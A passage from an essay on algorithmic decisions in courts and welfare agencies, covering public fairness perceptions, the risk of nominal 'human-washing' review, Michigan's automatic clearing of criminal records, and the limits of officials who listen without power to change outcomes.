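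An algorithm that offers both a hearing and a clear decision therefore scores about as well as a human who offers neither. That comparison is fair for the American bail hearings that last under five minutes, but a human judge who offers both still scores higher than the algorithm. In an exploratory analysis of this gap, participants' doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to matter more than doubts about whether it understood John. If that is right, the gap could shrink as people come to trust the accuracy of such systems.

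The participants were reading about someone else, and research on the subject is mixed. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes some studies in which people rated algorithms as fairer than humans and others that found no difference.

A newer study with 7,651 participants is more troubling. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added a third arrangement, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. Some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice of a talk on the research. Adding the human closed the fairness gap completely, even when the review was minimal, except among Black liberals, for whom part of the gap remained.

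The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look legitimate. Green predicted this effect from his survey of policies, and the experiments support his prediction. If the public cannot tell a careful review from one that takes 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's reportedly did, public confidence does not show whether a review is good.

### Clearing criminal records without being asked

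Leniency does not require a hearing. Many US states let people clear an old conviction from the public record after some years without reoffending, so that employers and landlords no longer see it. Traditionally, the person had to petition a court. In Michigan, this required an application, fingerprints, a fee and usually a hearing, after which a judge decided.

Michigan's procedure for clearing criminal records had everything that defenders of human judgment ask for, but J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr (2020) found in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* that only 6.5 per cent of eligible people got their record cleared within five years of qualifying. Most eligible people never applied, so judges were not the main obstacle. Many did not know they could apply, or could not face the cost and the paperwork. The few who succeeded rarely reoffended, and their wages rose.

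Pennsylvania passed the first law to automate the clearing of criminal records in 2018, and Michigan followed in 2020. Since April 2023, Michigan's software has searched the state's records and cleared up to four misdemeanours after seven years and up to two felonies after ten for each person, without requiring an application. The state said more than a million people would have at least one conviction cleared at the start.

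The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share and the other a count, and Michigan widened eligibility in the same reform. But the difference is still large. Out of every 1,000 people who qualified under the old system, 65 got relief within five years. An automatic system should reach nearly everyone who qualifies and has complete records, and it reaches people who are ashamed or badly informed as readily as people with a lawyer.

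Any empathy in this process came from legislators when they wrote the law, because they understood how an old conviction can make it harder to find work. The software has none, and no official hears from the people affected. This leniency could be written into law because its grounds, the time passed and a clean record since the conviction, are the same in every case and already in the database.

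The rule still misses some people. Serious violent offences do not qualify, however much the person has changed, and a third felony does not qualify even if all three date from one bad year of addiction. A misspelt name or a missing court result can hide an eligible conviction from the software, and a private background-check company may keep selling an old copy of the record. The rule also clears some people whom a judge would have had good reason to refuse.

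Michigan kept the petition process for people the automatic rule doesn't cover, who can have up to three felonies cleared if a judge agrees. This seems the right division of work, because automation handles the common cases and leaves judges more time to hear from people such as a man whose three felonies all came from one bad year. But these people still need to know that they can petition.

### Listening without power

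If software makes the decision, the official who listens may be able to do nothing except calm people down. The robot-court experiments support this objection. Participants thought a hearing made the procedure fairer, even though John lost whether or not he had one. An agency that wanted fewer complaints could hire kind listeners and leave its rules unchanged. It might not even need to hire people, since comforting messages written by AI are rated so highly. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* similarly argues that a reviewer "who can only approve is evidence of process, not accountability."

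People may value acknowledgement even when they lose, but only if the official is honest that their explanation cannot change the result. A claimant who spends an hour explaining her situation because she believes it might help has a new grievance when she finds out that it could not.

The best reply is that officials who listen can learn facts the software lacks. Suppose software stops a woman's disability benefit because it finds no hospital records since March. An official calls her and learns that she has moved and that her new hospital never sent its files. The official cannot overrule the software but can get the files and run the claim again, and the benefit resumes. Coglianese's proposal includes practical assistance as well as sympathy, and in cases like this the assistance is enough to correct the decision.

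Running the claim again does not help when the facts are complete and the rule is the problem. Suppose the software stopped a woman's benefit because she missed a compulsory medical examination, and the official learns that she was at her son's funeral. The official needs to be able to suspend the decision and send it to someone who can make an exception, for example under a hardship clause like the one the Dutch added in 2020. Without that power, the objection stands. The studies in the 2021 review suggest that the public would notice the difference, because people rated algorithmic decisions as fairer when they had some control over the outcome.

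Huq's worry about appeals also applies here, since exceptions will go to those who answer the telephone and explain themselves well. The agency can reduce this unfairness by recording why it made each exception. If twenty people have missed an examination because of a death in the family, the agency can check the register of deaths before stopping anyone's benefit, so that the next bereaved claimant will not have to call.
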